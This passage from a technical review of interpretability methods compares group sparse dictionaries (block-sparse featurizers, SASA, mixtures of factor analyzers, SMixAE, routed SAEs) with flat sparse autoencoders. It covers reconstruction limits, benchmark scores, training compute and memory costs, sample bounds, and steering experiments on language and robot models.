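An MFA's reconstruction looks like a group dictionary's because both add up vectors multiplied by coefficients, but the MFA's responsibilities must add up to 1. They are the probabilities that each component alone produced the activation. Responsibilities of 0.5 for a weekday component and 0.5 for a place-name component mean that the activation came from one or the other, not that it contains both features.

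Suppose an activation is $u + v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular contributions of length 1 from two features. Each feature has its own component, which estimates that feature's contribution perfectly. If the responsibilities are equal, the reconstruction is $(u+v)/2$, with a squared error of 0.5. If one component has all the responsibility, the reconstruction is just $u$ or $v$, and the error is 1. Adding the two estimates without weighting them would give no error. A weighted average could also equal $u + v$ if each component doubled its estimate, but each component estimates its code as if it were the only one involved.

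To represent the sum accurately, the mixture needs a component for the combination. With 100 features of which any two may occur together, there are

$$\binom{100}{2} = 4{,}950$$

pairs. If every feature is two-dimensional, a group dictionary needs 100 groups, or 200 directions. A mixture with one component per pair needs 4,950 components of rank 4, or 19,800 loadings and 4,950 means. With three features at a time, the number of combinations rises to 161,700.

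Each pair component also learns from much less data. If all pairs are equally common, 100 million activations contain each feature 2 million times but each pair only about 20,200 times. A group dictionary can use every occurrence of a feature to learn its subspace, while the mixture has to learn that subspace separately for each of the 99 pairs that include the feature.

Real features don't combine so freely, and a mixture needs components only for the combinations that occur. A mixture can also assign each activation by its strongest feature and treat the other features as local variation or noise. But an activation that combines known features in a new way may still lie far from every component. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that MFAs poorly reconstruct activations in rare and unfamiliar regions, and that adding components doesn't guarantee a good fit in regions missing from the training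 data.

Fel and colleagues tested an MFA on the Manifold Zoo, where each input combines four of 128 features. There are about 10.7 million possible combinations, far too many for each to have its own component. When the components were matched to features in the same way as BSF groups, they explained on average 38% of the variance in their features' contributions, compared with 93% to 97% for the BSFs. The MFA's full reconstruction never explained more than about 47% of the total variance. For comparison, a model that perfectly reproduced one of four equally strong features and ignored the others would explain 25%.

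Despite these low scores, the mixture had learned many of the right subspaces but could not combine them. Fel and colleagues showed this by discarding the responsibilities and using the loadings as a group dictionary. For each activation, they selected the few subspaces that fitted it best and found their codes jointly by least squares, in some cases after brief further training with TopK selection. Recovery rose from 0.38 to 0.88.

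This repair, which Fel and colleagues call a heuristic, drops the assumption the MFA was trained on. It also requires solving a least-squares problem for each activation, while a BSF computes its codes in one pass. Fel and colleagues consider a probabilistic model with several active factors a promising next step.

### Results on concepts and tasks

Single components can still be useful despite the limits on adding features. Shafran and colleagues measured how much of a reconstruction's total length came from parts that people or a language model judged interpretable in context, and found 96% for MFAs and 29% for flat SAEs. The comparison isn't entirely even, because an MFA reconstruction has only two parts, a mean and a local offset, and the researchers judged the offsets differently from SAE latents. In steering, the median score for MFA means was roughly twice that for SAE latents on Gemma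 and about a third higher on Llama, where layer 8 was an exception.

Further tests measured whether components isolate the information a model uses for a task. In RAVEL, which uses facts about places, the goal is to change one attribute, such as the continent. In a multiple-choice task, the goal is to change the model's record of the correct answer's position in the list. The MFAs in these tests had only 25 to 250 components. On Gemma, they scored 85.7% for continents and 80.2% on multiple choice, compared with 71.7% and 64.9% for SAEs.

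On RAVEL, the means alone and factor analysis with a single component each did as well as the whole MFA. For multiple choice, both the mixture and the loadings were necessary. On Gemma, the means alone scored 39%, and a single component scored 35%. The local subspaces therefore carry information that neither the regions nor one global subspace provides.

In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested how well different methods represent concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days of the week. They drew random points from each method's representation of a concept, moved a language model's activation toward those points, and had another model judge the resulting text. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines relevance to the concept, fluency, adherence to the original instruction, and the variety of members mentioned. For the MFA, they used labeled examples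 to choose the one component most associated with the concept.

On Gemma-3-1B, the MFA scored an average of 1.40 across concepts, compared with 0.99 for a flat SAE. Subspaces fitted directly to examples of each concept scored 1.54 to 1.59. Drawing points in all directions around the concept's average activation, without any learned subspace, scored 1.39, so much of the MFA's advantage over the SAE on this model may come from a mean in the right place. Drawing points around the average did considerably worse on the other three models.

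Scores for the days of the week varied more between models:

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | 1.34 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Flat SAE | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Factor analysis on weekday examples | 1.80 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.72 |

Factor analysis is an MFA with one component, so its high scores show that a single mean and a few loadings can represent weekdays well. The MFA's 0.32 on Llama therefore probably comes from how the mixture divided the space or which component the researchers selected. If the weekdays are split among several components, selecting one would leave out some days. Refitting a single component to all the weekday activations avoids this problem but requires knowing the concept in advance.

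### SMixAE and its repair

Francel's SMixAE combines contributions from several units, as a group dictionary does, but computes each unit's code with a small nonlinear network called an expert. Fel and colleagues describe its forward pass as follows:

1. A linear map with an offset turns the activation into a long list of hidden numbers. A leaky rectifier leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor.
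2. SMixAE divides the hidden numbers among its experts, and each expert reduces its share to a short code, the bottleneck.
3. The selection rule compares the norms of all codes across the whole batch and keeps the largest.
4. The decoder multiplies each surviving code by a matrix belonging to its expert and then by a matrix that all experts share.

On the Manifold Zoo, SMixAE scored 0.71, better than a flat SAE's 0.53 but well below the BSFs. Fel and colleagues note that Francel had already reported SMixAE's failure on this task. They then removed the leaky rectifier and selected experts separately for each input, which raised the score to 0.85. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

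An expert can undo the leaky rectifier as a rectified group would, by pairing opposite directions. If $f$ is the leaky rectifier with factor $s$ for negative numbers, then

$$f(a) - f(-a) = (1+s)\,a,$$

which is again proportional to the signed value $a$, but training has to discover the pairing.

Batch selection can distribute experts badly between inputs. Suppose a batch has two inputs and we keep an average of two experts per input. The four largest norms are 9, 8, 7 and 6 on the first input and 5, 4, 2 and 1 on the second. Selecting across the batch keeps four experts for the first input and none for the second, while selecting per input keeps two for each. Every Manifold Zoo input contains exactly four features, so keeping a fixed number of experts per input suits that data. Real activations may contain varying numbers of features, in which case batch selection could help. Fel and colleagues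 leave batch selection in BSFs to future work.

The repair also removes most of the differences between SMixAE and a group dictionary. Without the rectifier, each expert's two-layer encoder reduces to a single linear map, and the new selection rule is the same as the Vanilla BSF's. The improvement is therefore evidence for signed codes and per-input selection, not for nonlinear units. The remaining gap to the BSFs could come from the shared decoder matrix, the initialization or the tuning.

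Even the original SMixAE doesn't produce curved units if its decoder is linear, as the description suggests. Each expert's contributions then lie in a flat subspace whose dimension is at most the size of its bottleneck, and the nonlinearity affects only how the expert computes the code. A nonlinear decoder could trace a whole circle from one number, the angle. But no continuous encoder could give every point on the circle a different number, because any continuous function from a circle to single numbers gives some pair of opposite points the same value. A network can approximate the jump from 360 degrees back to 0 with a steep slope, but activations near the jump would have unreliable codes. Using two coordinates avoids the jump, but a linear group also needs only two to represent a circle.

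VAEase, the model in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025), is based on variational autoencoders, whose encoders output a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. The paper proves that the global minima of VAEase's loss recover certain data spread over a union of manifolds. It also reports that VAEase estimates the manifolds' dimensions accurately and produces sparser codes than SAEs of equal capacity without worse reconstruction, in tests that include language model activations. As with SASA's theorem, this doesn't guarantee that training reaches a global minimum. A union is also a weaker structure than a sum, because each point lies on one manifold, as each activation in an MFA comes from one component. If activations are sums of points from several manifolds, the theorem would at best apply to the larger manifolds formed by combining them, and the number of those grows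 as quickly as the number of components in a mixture.

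## The cost of encoding, constraints and training data

A group dictionary doesn't need a separate component for every combination of features, but it still has to score every group on every token. Selection depends on the norms of the codes, so the encoder has to compute all the codes before the selection rule can discard any. Most of the arithmetic in a training step therefore goes into codes that the selection rule discards, and allowing fewer active groups doesn't reduce that arithmetic.

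### Operations in one training step

Multiplying an activation of $d$ numbers by an encoder with $G \times b$ columns takes about $2dGb$ operations, counting each multiplication and each addition as one. The decoder adds up only the directions of the $k$ active groups, which takes about $2dkb$ operations. One configuration in the DINOv3 sweep of Fel and colleagues has $d = 768$, $G = 32{,}768$, $b = 3$ and $k = 16$, with $T = 8{,}192$ activations in a batch. The table gives the compute needed at this size for a forward pass and for two operations that enforce constraints on the groups.

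| Operation | Formula | Number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding a batch | $2dGbT$ | 1.2 trillion |
| Decoding a batch | $2dkbT$ | 0.6 billion |
| One QR pass over all groups | $2db^2G$ | 0.45 billion |
| Overlaps between all pairs of groups | $2d(Gb)^2$ | 15 trillion |

Encoding takes about 2,000 times as many operations as decoding. The gradient computation can use sparsity too, because inactive groups receive no gradient from the reconstruction error. Without using sparsity, a flat SAE performs six matrix products of equal size per step, two in the forward pass and four for the gradients. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines (kernels) that avoid the dense version of every product except encoding. With very sparse codes, this reduces the arithmetic up to sixfold, from 7.4 trillion operations to 1.2 trillion in the example. Their auxiliary loss adds only about 10% to the computation,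 since it reuses scores the encoder already computed.

### Constraints within and between groups

The QR pass that keeps a Grassmannian BSF's directions orthonormal takes $b/T$ times as many operations as encoding a batch. This is 0.04% with $b = 3$ and would be 0.4% with $b = 32$. Running the pass only every 20 steps lowers the average further. Its share of the running time is larger than these percentages suggest, because each pass consists of 32,768 separate factorizations of small matrices, which GPUs handle less efficiently than one large matrix product.

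SASA's rank penalty also needs little arithmetic if the implementation avoids large matrices. On GPT-2, the map $W_gD_g$ is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 6. Its nonzero singular values are the square roots of the nonzero eigenvalues of the 6 × 6 matrix $(W_g^\top W_g)(D_gD_g^\top)$. Building the two factors for all 4,096 groups takes about 0.45 billion operations, compared with 155 billion for encoding a batch of 4,096 tokens.

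Comparing every group with every other group takes $Gb/T$ times as much computation as encoding, or 12 times in the example. Computing each pair only once halves this. The full table of products between directions would contain 9.7 billion numbers and take up 39 GB. Doubling the number of groups doubles the computation needed for encoding but quadruples the computation needed for this comparison.

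Tournament Top-K, in which overlapping groups compete for a feature, needs these overlaps. Computing all of them takes only 0.15 billion operations for 256 groups in 128 dimensions, as in the Manifold Zoo tests. A large dictionary would need a shortcut. Recomputing the table of overlaps every 1,000 steps would add about 1% to the encoding compute in the example, though the overlaps would be slightly out of date. Comparing only the 32 highest-ranked groups on each token would add about 5%.

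### Memory for weights and scores

Training with Adam requires storing each weight's value, its gradient and two running averages, which takes 16 bytes per weight at 32-bit precision. A larger example is a dictionary for Mistral-7B, where $d = 4{,}096$, with $2^{20}$ (about a million) groups of dimension 8.

| | 32,768 groups, $b = 3$, $d = 768$ | A million groups, $b = 8$, $d = 4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|
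| Weights, separate encoder | 151 million | 69 billion |
| Weights, tied encoder | 75 million | 34 billion |
| Training memory, separate encoder | 2.4 GB | 1,100 GB |
| Training memory, tied encoder | 1.2 GB | 550 GB |
| Scores for 8,192 tokens | 3.2 GB | 275 GB |

The smaller dictionary fits easily on one GPU. The larger one would fill 14 GPUs of 80 GB each before storing any scores, or seven with a tied encoder. Tying halves the memory for weights but not the computation needed for encoding, because the dictionary still multiplies each activation by every direction. A flat SAE with a million latents and a separate encoder would need 137 GB, an eighth as much as the dictionary with a million groups of eight.

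The scores can take more memory than the weights. Gao and colleagues found that the scores made up much of the memory in their largest runs. A group dictionary could reduce memory use by encoding the groups one portion at a time and keeping only the $k$ strongest found so far, since the gradients need only the selected codes. In the smaller example, those codes take up about 1.6 MB per batch.

### Spreading groups over several devices

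When a dictionary is too large for one device, several devices can each hold part of it. Gao and colleagues divided their largest flat SAE, with 16 million latents, into 512 parts. An SAE has too few layers to benefit from two common methods, splitting the network by layer and loading one layer's weights at a time. At the largest sizes, a straightforward implementation could be ten times slower than theirs.

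Each device scored its own latents, but finding the $k$ largest required a comparison across all devices. To reduce the traffic, the researchers limited each device to a capacity factor of 2, which normally means twice its equal share of the candidates. This limit can exclude some of the strongest units. Suppose 16 active groups are spread randomly over eight devices and each device may submit four candidates per token. The limit would then exclude an average of about 0.4 of the 16 groups per token, and weaker groups would replace them.

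Group dictionaries should fit this scheme if every group stays whole on one device. Computing a norm then requires no communication, and a device sends one norm per candidate instead of $b$ coordinates. If a group's directions lay on different devices, the devices would have to combine partial norms for all groups before selecting any, which in the smaller example means 268 million numbers, or about 1.1 GB, per batch. With whole groups, each device can also run the QR pass and compute the rank penalty locally. Overlaps between groups on different devices would still require moving the directions.

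The selection rule also affects how much devices must communicate. A Group Lasso BSF compares each group's norm with that group's own threshold, so devices do not need to compare norms with each other. SASA's Mistral-7B dictionary would need more communication during training, because Dalili and Mahdavi select the strongest groups across a whole batch. After training, they switch to a fixed threshold, which each device could apply separately.

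With larger batches, work done once per step takes up a smaller share of the computation. Gao and colleagues used 131,072 tokens per batch in most experiments, while earlier work commonly used 2,048 or 4,096. They found that the final error depended little on batch size if they tuned the other settings. With 131,072 tokens per batch, computing all overlaps for the smaller example's dictionary would take 0.75 times as many operations as encoding, instead of 12 times.

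The sparse GPU routines need only small changes to handle groups. They would fetch $b$ adjacent directions for each selected group, and GPUs read adjacent numbers faster than scattered ones. Further improvements to decoding may save little time. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) reports that computing the squared error in the same routine as decoding shortened a step by 5%, from 10.5 to 9.9 milliseconds. That test used 65,536 flat latents and only 64 activations per batch, so the saving may differ for batches of thousands.

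Neither Dalili and Mahdavi nor Fel and colleagues describe training a group dictionary across several devices. Each SASA run used a single 80 GB GPU. The proposals above for groups therefore follow from the engineering of flat SAEs and the structure of the group model, and neither paper tests them.

### Routing activations to part of the dictionary

Sparse routines and extra devices still leave the encoder scoring everything. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this by dividing a flat SAE into $N$ smaller SAEs, called experts. A small linear layer, the router, picks one expert for each activation, and only that expert scores its latents. With $M$ latents in total, encoding a token takes

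$$2d\left(N + \frac{M}{N}\right)$$

operations instead of $2dM$, where the first term is the cost of the router. For 98,304 latents and 64 experts, the cost falls from 151 million operations per token to 2.5 million. Training multiplies the expert's output by the router's probability for that expert, which gives the router a gradient. An additional loss encourages the router to use all experts equally.

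On GPT-2, these Switch SAEs often matched the error of flat TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute, but they reconstructed less accurately with the same total number of latents. The difference was small for the activations passed from layer to layer and larger for the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks. For the feed-forward outputs of layer 2, the next-token score fell from 88.8% to 70.1% with eight experts.

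Duplicate features explain part of the loss. Suppose the router sends text about sport to one expert and text about finance to another. Both kinds of text mention weekdays, so each expert needs its own latents for them. Mudide and colleagues found that 5% to 10% of decoder directions in Switch SAEs had a neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.9, while flat TopK SAEs had none. A mixture of factor analyzers has a similar problem, because it has to learn a feature again in each region where the feature occurs.

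Using several experts at once reduces the duplication. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had two or more experts score each activation and selected the $k$ strongest latents across all of them. They also added a trainable factor that amplifies each encoder direction's difference from its expert's average. They report 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than earlier routed SAEs. Most of the benefit came from using two experts instead of one. Some duplicates remained. For the word "apples", two latents in the same expert both represented the company Apple.

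To equalize compute, Xu and colleagues compared a routed SAE of 24,576 latents with flat SAEs of only 768, no more than the dimension of the activations. With 32 to 128 active latents, the routed SAE's error was 37% to 43% lower than the next-best method's. This is good evidence that routing helps at a fixed compute budget, but it doesn't show that a routed SAE matches a flat one of the same width.

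Whole groups could be routed in the same way. The chosen experts would score their groups, and the selection rule would compare the norms of those groups. Routing would reduce computation and the memory needed for scores, but all the weights would still have to be stored, and each duplicate group would waste $b$ directions instead of one. SMixAE doesn't get these savings because every one of its experts computes a code before selection.

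A linear router also causes a problem for groups. Opposite points on a circle around the origin have opposite scores along any direction in its plane, so the router might send half the days of the week to one expert and half to another. Both experts would then need a group for the weekday plane, and neither group would respond to the whole week, which removes the main advantage of using groups. A router that scored the length of an activation's projection onto a small subspace would give opposite points the same score.

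Xu and colleagues' amplification factor would also need changes. The average of an expert's encoder directions depends on the arbitrary basis inside each group, so rotating a group would change the result. Computing one factor per group from basis-independent quantities would avoid this, but it would differ from the method they tested.

### Generating the activations

An SAE's training data come from running another network, which can take longer than training the SAE. Dalili and Mahdavi found that producing Mistral-7B activations for a million tokens took about 25 times as long as SASA's forward and backward passes on them.

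This ratio is based on the time for a full forward pass through Mistral-7B's 32 layers, although SASA uses only the input to layer 8. Stopping there would skip about three quarters of the computation and lower the ratio to roughly 6. One full pass could also supply activations for dictionaries at all 32 layers, in which case the forward-pass time per dictionary would be less than the time for SASA's own passes.

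Stored activations can be reused without running the model again. At 16-bit precision, the activations for the 500 million tokens in SASA's Mistral-7B run would take up about 4.1 TB. Fel and colleagues trained each BSF with three passes over stored activations, and a sweep like theirs can use the same files for all 288 dictionaries. The compute needed to generate activations therefore matters most for a single large run that uses each activation once.

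It also matters less as the dictionary grows, because encoding takes more compute while running Mistral-7B takes the same amount. If SASA's training time grows in proportion to its number of groups, it would equal the time for a full forward pass at about 100,000 groups of dimension 8, and the time for a pass to layer 8 at about 25,000. At a million groups, encoding one token would take 69 billion operations, nearly five times as many as running the token through all of Mistral-7B.

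### How many samples a subspace needs

Dalili and Mahdavi argue that splitting a feature increases the amount of data required, because training needs examples for every fragment. They support this with two results about a single feature whose values lie on a sphere of radius $t$ in $d_i$ dimensions.

For the undivided subspace, they assume independent samples spread evenly over the whole sphere, with no noise and no other features. They estimate the subspace by taking the $d_i$ directions in which the samples have the largest mean square. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every point of the feature lies within $\varepsilon$ of this estimate if the number of samples satisfies

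$$n \ge 128 \left(\frac{d_i\, t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2} \log(2d/\delta).$$

The fragmented case concerns a fixed dictionary of $N$ directions that assigns each sample to the nearest one. For every direction to receive at least one sample with probability $1-\delta$, the number of samples must satisfy

$$n \ge (N-1)\log\!\left(\frac{N(1-\delta)}{\delta}\right).$$

This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect every item in a set. The last few directions take the longest to cover, because by then most new samples go to directions that already have one.

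For a three-dimensional feature in GPT-2, with an error of 10% and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound for the subspace is about 1.2 million samples. Covering the sphere takes at least 200 single directions, and reaching all 200 requires at least 1,640 samples. The 1.2 million samples are sufficient, but 1,640 is a minimum that may not be enough, so these numbers don't show that the fragmented dictionary needs less data.

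The bound for the subspace is very loose. Without noise, any three samples that don't lie in a common plane through the origin determine a three-dimensional subspace exactly. The comparison is then between three samples and at least 1,640, which supports Dalili and Mahdavi's conclusion more strongly than their theorem does. Their formulas alone clearly favor the subspace only in four or more dimensions, because as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the bound for the subspace grows as $(t/\varepsilon)^2$, while the number of fragments grows at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{d_i-1}$.

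Real training differs from both cases. Other active features contribute to every activation, so the strongest directions in the data are not those of any one feature. Flat SAEs use many latents at once and don't have to divide a sphere into 200 regions. Learning a direction also takes more than one sample. The results describe a possible drawback of splitting, but we can't use them to predict how many tokens SASA or a flat SAE needs.

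The bounds are also numbers of feature occurrences, not tokens. If a feature appears on one token in 10,000, then 1,640 occurrences require about 16 million tokens on average. At that rate, the 300 million tokens in SASA's GPT-2 run would contain about 30,000 occurrences.

Measurements on flat SAEs give a better idea of how data and computation grow together. The number of training tokens needed grows as the 0.6th power of the number of latents on GPT-2, as already described, and Gao and colleagues found a power of 0.65 on GPT-4. At these rates, an SAE ten times wider needs four to four and a half times as many activations. Each activation would also take ten times as much computation to encode, so total encoding computation would grow by a factor of 40 to 45. If group dictionaries follow a similar trend, encoding will become a larger obstacle than data as they grow.

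## What has been trained so far, beside the largest flat dictionaries

The group dictionaries described below are all too small to have run into these encoding problems. Flat SAEs passed ten million latents in 2024, while the widest of these group dictionaries has about 131,000 decoder columns (directions). The widest SASA dictionary on a language model has 49,152.

### The published runs

OpenAI's SAE on GPT-4 and Anthropic's on Claude 3 Sonnet, both from 2024, remain the usual references for scale. Later releases of flat SAEs cover more models and layers. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope among them and adds a set for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The millions in the title are a total across many dictionaries. The SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B have 65,536 latents each and cover three sites in each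 of 28 layers, for a total of about 5.5 million latents.

The table lists these flat SAEs alongside the group dictionaries. The last row covers 32 layers of three robot models, with one dictionary per layer.

| Dictionary | Model and layer | $d$ | Units | $b$ | Decoder columns | Training activations | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, OpenAI | GPT-4, late layer | undisclosed | 16 million | 1 | 16 million | 40 billion | split into 512 parts |
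| Flat, Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | undisclosed | 34 million | 1 | 34 million | – | – |
| Flat, He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, every layer | 2,048 | 65,536 | 1 | 65,536 | up to 9 billion | 14 H20 GPUs |
| SASA | GPT-2 Small, layer 7 | 768 | 4,096 | 6 | 24,576 | 300 million | one A100 |
| SASA | Mistral-7B, layer 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8 | 32,768 | 500 million | one A100 |
| BSF | DINOv3, final layer | 768 | 4,096 to 32,768 | 1 to 32 | up to 131,072 | three passes over stored patches | – |
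| BSF | MolmoAct2, π0.5, MolmoBot | – | at least 2,974 | 3 | at least 8,922 | 50 million, ten passes | one H200 |

The minimum for the robot models comes from the highest feature number the researchers mention for one layer, 2973. Fel and colleagues also trained a BSF with groups of 16 on SDXL, an image generator. They fixed the code of a group for pretzels during four steps of image generation, and different values produced different kinds of pretzel.

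OpenAI's SAE has more than 300 times as many columns as the widest SASA dictionary and about 2,000 times as many units. It trained on 80 times as many activations as SASA's Mistral-7B run. It also has about 120 times as many columns as the widest BSF on DINOv3. The underlying models differ in size too. The language models with group dictionaries range from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to Qwen3-8B. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, the model its SAE was trained on. The largest mixtures of factor analyzers, with 352,000 vectors, are wider than any of these group dictionaries but still much narrower than the largest flat dictionaries.

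Based on the timings Dalili and Mahdavi report, their Mistral-7B run should have taken about 28 hours on one GPU, including only about one hour for SASA's forward and backward passes. Closing the gap would require 512 times as many columns and 80 times as many tokens. If time grows in proportion to both, SASA's passes would take about 45,000 GPU-hours and running Mistral-7B about 2,200. A large laboratory could manage that, but it is a lot for a university group with one GPU. Dalili and Mahdavi listed the compute needed for very large models as a limitation in an earlier version of their paper.

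A wider dictionary isn't always better. On the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that SAEs with 65,536 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than SAEs with about 16,000, when both had the same number of active latents. They suggest that the wider SAEs split stable features into less consistent pieces, but they did not test this.

### SASA against flat SAEs on GPT-2

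Dalili and Mahdavi ran the most thorough comparison on a language model, using layer 7 of GPT-2. Every dictionary had 24,576 columns and was trained on 300 million tokens. The flat SAEs were TopK, BatchTopK (which selects the strongest latents across a whole batch), and Matryoshka (which trains nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct on their own). The results with 120 active coordinates were as follows.

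| Measure | SASA | Flat SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token score (higher is better) | 98.7% | 99.6% to 99.7% |
| First-letter absorption, mean | 11.3% | 21.7% to 37.5% |
| First-letter absorption, full | 8.7% | 21.4% to 35.0% |
| Family absorption, mean | 23.9% | 46.4% to 55.2% |
| Family absorption, full | 10.9% | 25.0% to 29.6% |
| Member prediction, up to 6 coordinates | 86.2% | 68.9% at best |
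| Member prediction, up to 24 coordinates | 94.8% | 86.7% at best |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 86.3% to 88.4% |

Unlike mean absorption, full absorption counts only cases where a feature's main units are all inactive and another unit does their work.

SASA does better than the flat SAEs on absorption and member prediction and worse on the other two measures. Its next-token score is 1.3 percentage points short of 100%, compared with 0.3 or 0.4 for the flat SAEs, so its reconstructions degrade the model's predictions three to four times as much.

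SASA's advantage on first letters also depends on the number of active coordinates, and is clear only at 120, the setting in the table. With 60, mean absorption was 9.1% for BatchTopK and 10.7% for SASA. With 240, it was 21.5% for SASA and 23.1% for TopK, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. SASA's lead on concept families is more consistent, though TopK's mean family absorption of 52.7% is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 18 points over three seeds.

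### How the claims changed between versions

An earlier version of the SASA paper made a stronger claim in its abstract, that SASA matched or exceeded standard SAEs with roughly half the training tokens. The claim rested on comparisons with published SAEs, and the current version keeps those comparisons in an appendix.

| | Columns | Tokens | Active coordinates | Next-token score | Variance explained |
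|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, published flat SAE | 24,576 | 300 million | 60 | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| GPT-2, SASA | 12,288 | 150 million | 60 | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| Mistral-7B, published flat SAE | 65,536 | 1 billion | 285 | 94.1% | 96.7% |
| Mistral-7B, SASA | 32,768 | 500 million | 80 | 95.1% | 98.6% |

SASA is slightly behind on GPT-2 and ahead on Mistral-7B, where it has half the columns and fewer than a third of the active coordinates. But both published SAEs use a ReLU with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which shrinks their codes, so SASA differs from them in its selection rule as well as its groups. On GPT-2, a flat TopK SAE with 12,288 columns and 60 active latents reached 99.2%, better than either dictionary in the table. Some or all of SASA's advantage on Mistral-7B could therefore come from its TopK-style rule.

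The absorption results changed more. The earlier version compared architectures trained on the same data and reported a mean first-letter absorption of 4.6% for SASA, 11.4% for TopK and 19.2% for BatchTopK. Its main GPT-2 runs had 12,288 columns and 60 active coordinates. At that size and sparsity, the current version reports 15.9% for SASA, 11.0% for TopK and 18.5% for BatchTopK. The scores for the two flat dictionaries barely changed, while SASA went from clearly best to worse than TopK.

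A change in SASA's training or in the scoring could have caused this. The earlier version describes an auxiliary loss that revives whole dead groups, and the current one describes a loss that revives single coordinates. Scores on this benchmark also changed for flat SAEs. The published Mistral-7B SAE had a mean absorption of 24.0% in the earlier version and 66.1% in the current one, though its reconstruction scores were the same in both.

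SASA also ranks lower on automated interpretability in the current version, where all three flat SAEs beat it. In the earlier version it scored 83.3%, between TopK at 83.1% and BatchTopK at 84.0%, and Dalili and Mahdavi described this as part of the best overall balance.

The earlier version said that recovery theory for block-sparse signals certifies SASA's choice of groups when several features are present. The current version leaves that question open.

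The current version also has better evidence because it adds the tests of concept families and member prediction, repeats its measurements over several seeds, and intervenes on Mistral-7B's month and weekday groups. The earlier version relied more on inspecting groups by hand. It emphasized one group whose six directions cover days, months and years, for which Engels and colleagues had found clusters of 9, 16 and 10 flat latents. Six directions can't capture everything in those 35 latents, however, because explaining 90% of the variance in GPT-2's raw activations on prompts about time takes 14 dimensions.

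### Group dictionaries on robot models

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) trains BSFs on three models, MolmoAct2, π0.5 and MolmoBot, to test whether groups help to control a model. These models turn camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state into movements. Earlier SAEs on such models averaged the activations of many tokens or used small datasets. The researchers instead kept every image, text and state token separate, which gave about 52 million activations from 45,344 recorded episodes for MolmoAct2.

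Their flat SAEs are BSFs with $b = 1$, trained with the same code and data and the same number of active coordinates. For both kinds, preprocessing removes tokens whose activation vectors are extremely long or short and subtracts the mean activation at each token position. Subtracting the mean also helps prevent dead features, which a large mean can cause.

The researchers also trained a version that gives more weight to errors that affect the robot's actions. Let $g_n$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the action tokens with respect to the activation, for example $n$. A reconstruction error $e$ changes that log-probability by about $e g_n^\top$, so its average squared effect over $N$ examples is

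$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (e g_n^\top)^2 = eFe^\top, \qquad F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n^\top g_n.$$

The matrix $F$ is called the empirical Fisher matrix. An error in a direction that never affects the action adds nothing to $eFe^\top$, however large the error. The training loss combines this term with ordinary squared error, which gets one fifth of the weight so that such directions are not ignored completely. The resulting BSFs explained less variance than ordinary ones but preserved the predicted actions better.

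To compare steering, the researchers put two objects at opposite ends of a table, told the robot to pick up one, and searched for a small set of features that would redirect it to the other. They tested each set on 52 held-out combinations of scene and instruction. Recovery is the redirection achieved by the edit as a share of the redirection achieved by replacing the full activation.

| What the edit changes | BSF groups | BSF coordinates | BSF recovery | SAE latents | SAE recovery |
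|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object the robot looks for | 2.15 | 6.45 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Where it perceives the objects | 20.40 | 61.20 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Where the arm should move | 1.00 | 3.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The BSFs needed fewer features for the first two edits, but each BSF feature has three coordinates, so the BSF edits changed more numbers in every case. The SAE edits to perceived position also transferred better to new conditions.

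On a real robot, the BSFs had a clearer advantage. The robot had to put an object in a basket while a fixed edit redirected it to a different object. It completed the task with the new object in 93.3% of 60 trials with BSF edits and 75.0% with SAE edits. On average, the BSF edits used 2.3 groups, or 7 coordinates, and the SAE edits used 2.5 latents. The search stopped adding features once a set recovered 75% of the full effect, so the experiment didn't test whether seven latents would have worked as well as the groups.

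In another experiment, the researchers found a group in π0.5 that is active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. They used it to identify recovery episodes in the training data, then fine-tuned the model without training it on those actions, which were about 1.4% of the total. When they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp, the fine-tuned model took 12.9 seconds to reopen it, compared with 3.1 seconds for the unmodified model. The fine-tuned model still completed every trial of an ordinary task. Selecting data with the group worked better than four other methods, including influence estimates and nearest neighbors. None of the four used a flat SAE, so the result is evidence that the group is useful, but not that it works better than single latents.

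### What a fair comparison has to match

Matching the number of decoder columns gives two dictionaries the same memory for weights and nearly the same compute for encoding, if both have separate encoders. They should also be trained on the same number of tokens, with the same number of passes over them.

Sparsity is harder to match because a BSF with 21 active groups of dimension 3 has as many active features as an SAE with 21 active latents, but as many active coordinates as an SAE with 63. Matching features gives the BSF three times as many numbers to reconstruct the activation with, while matching coordinates gives the SAE far more freedom in choosing which ones to combine. The robot researchers always state which of the two they match, and other papers could do the same.

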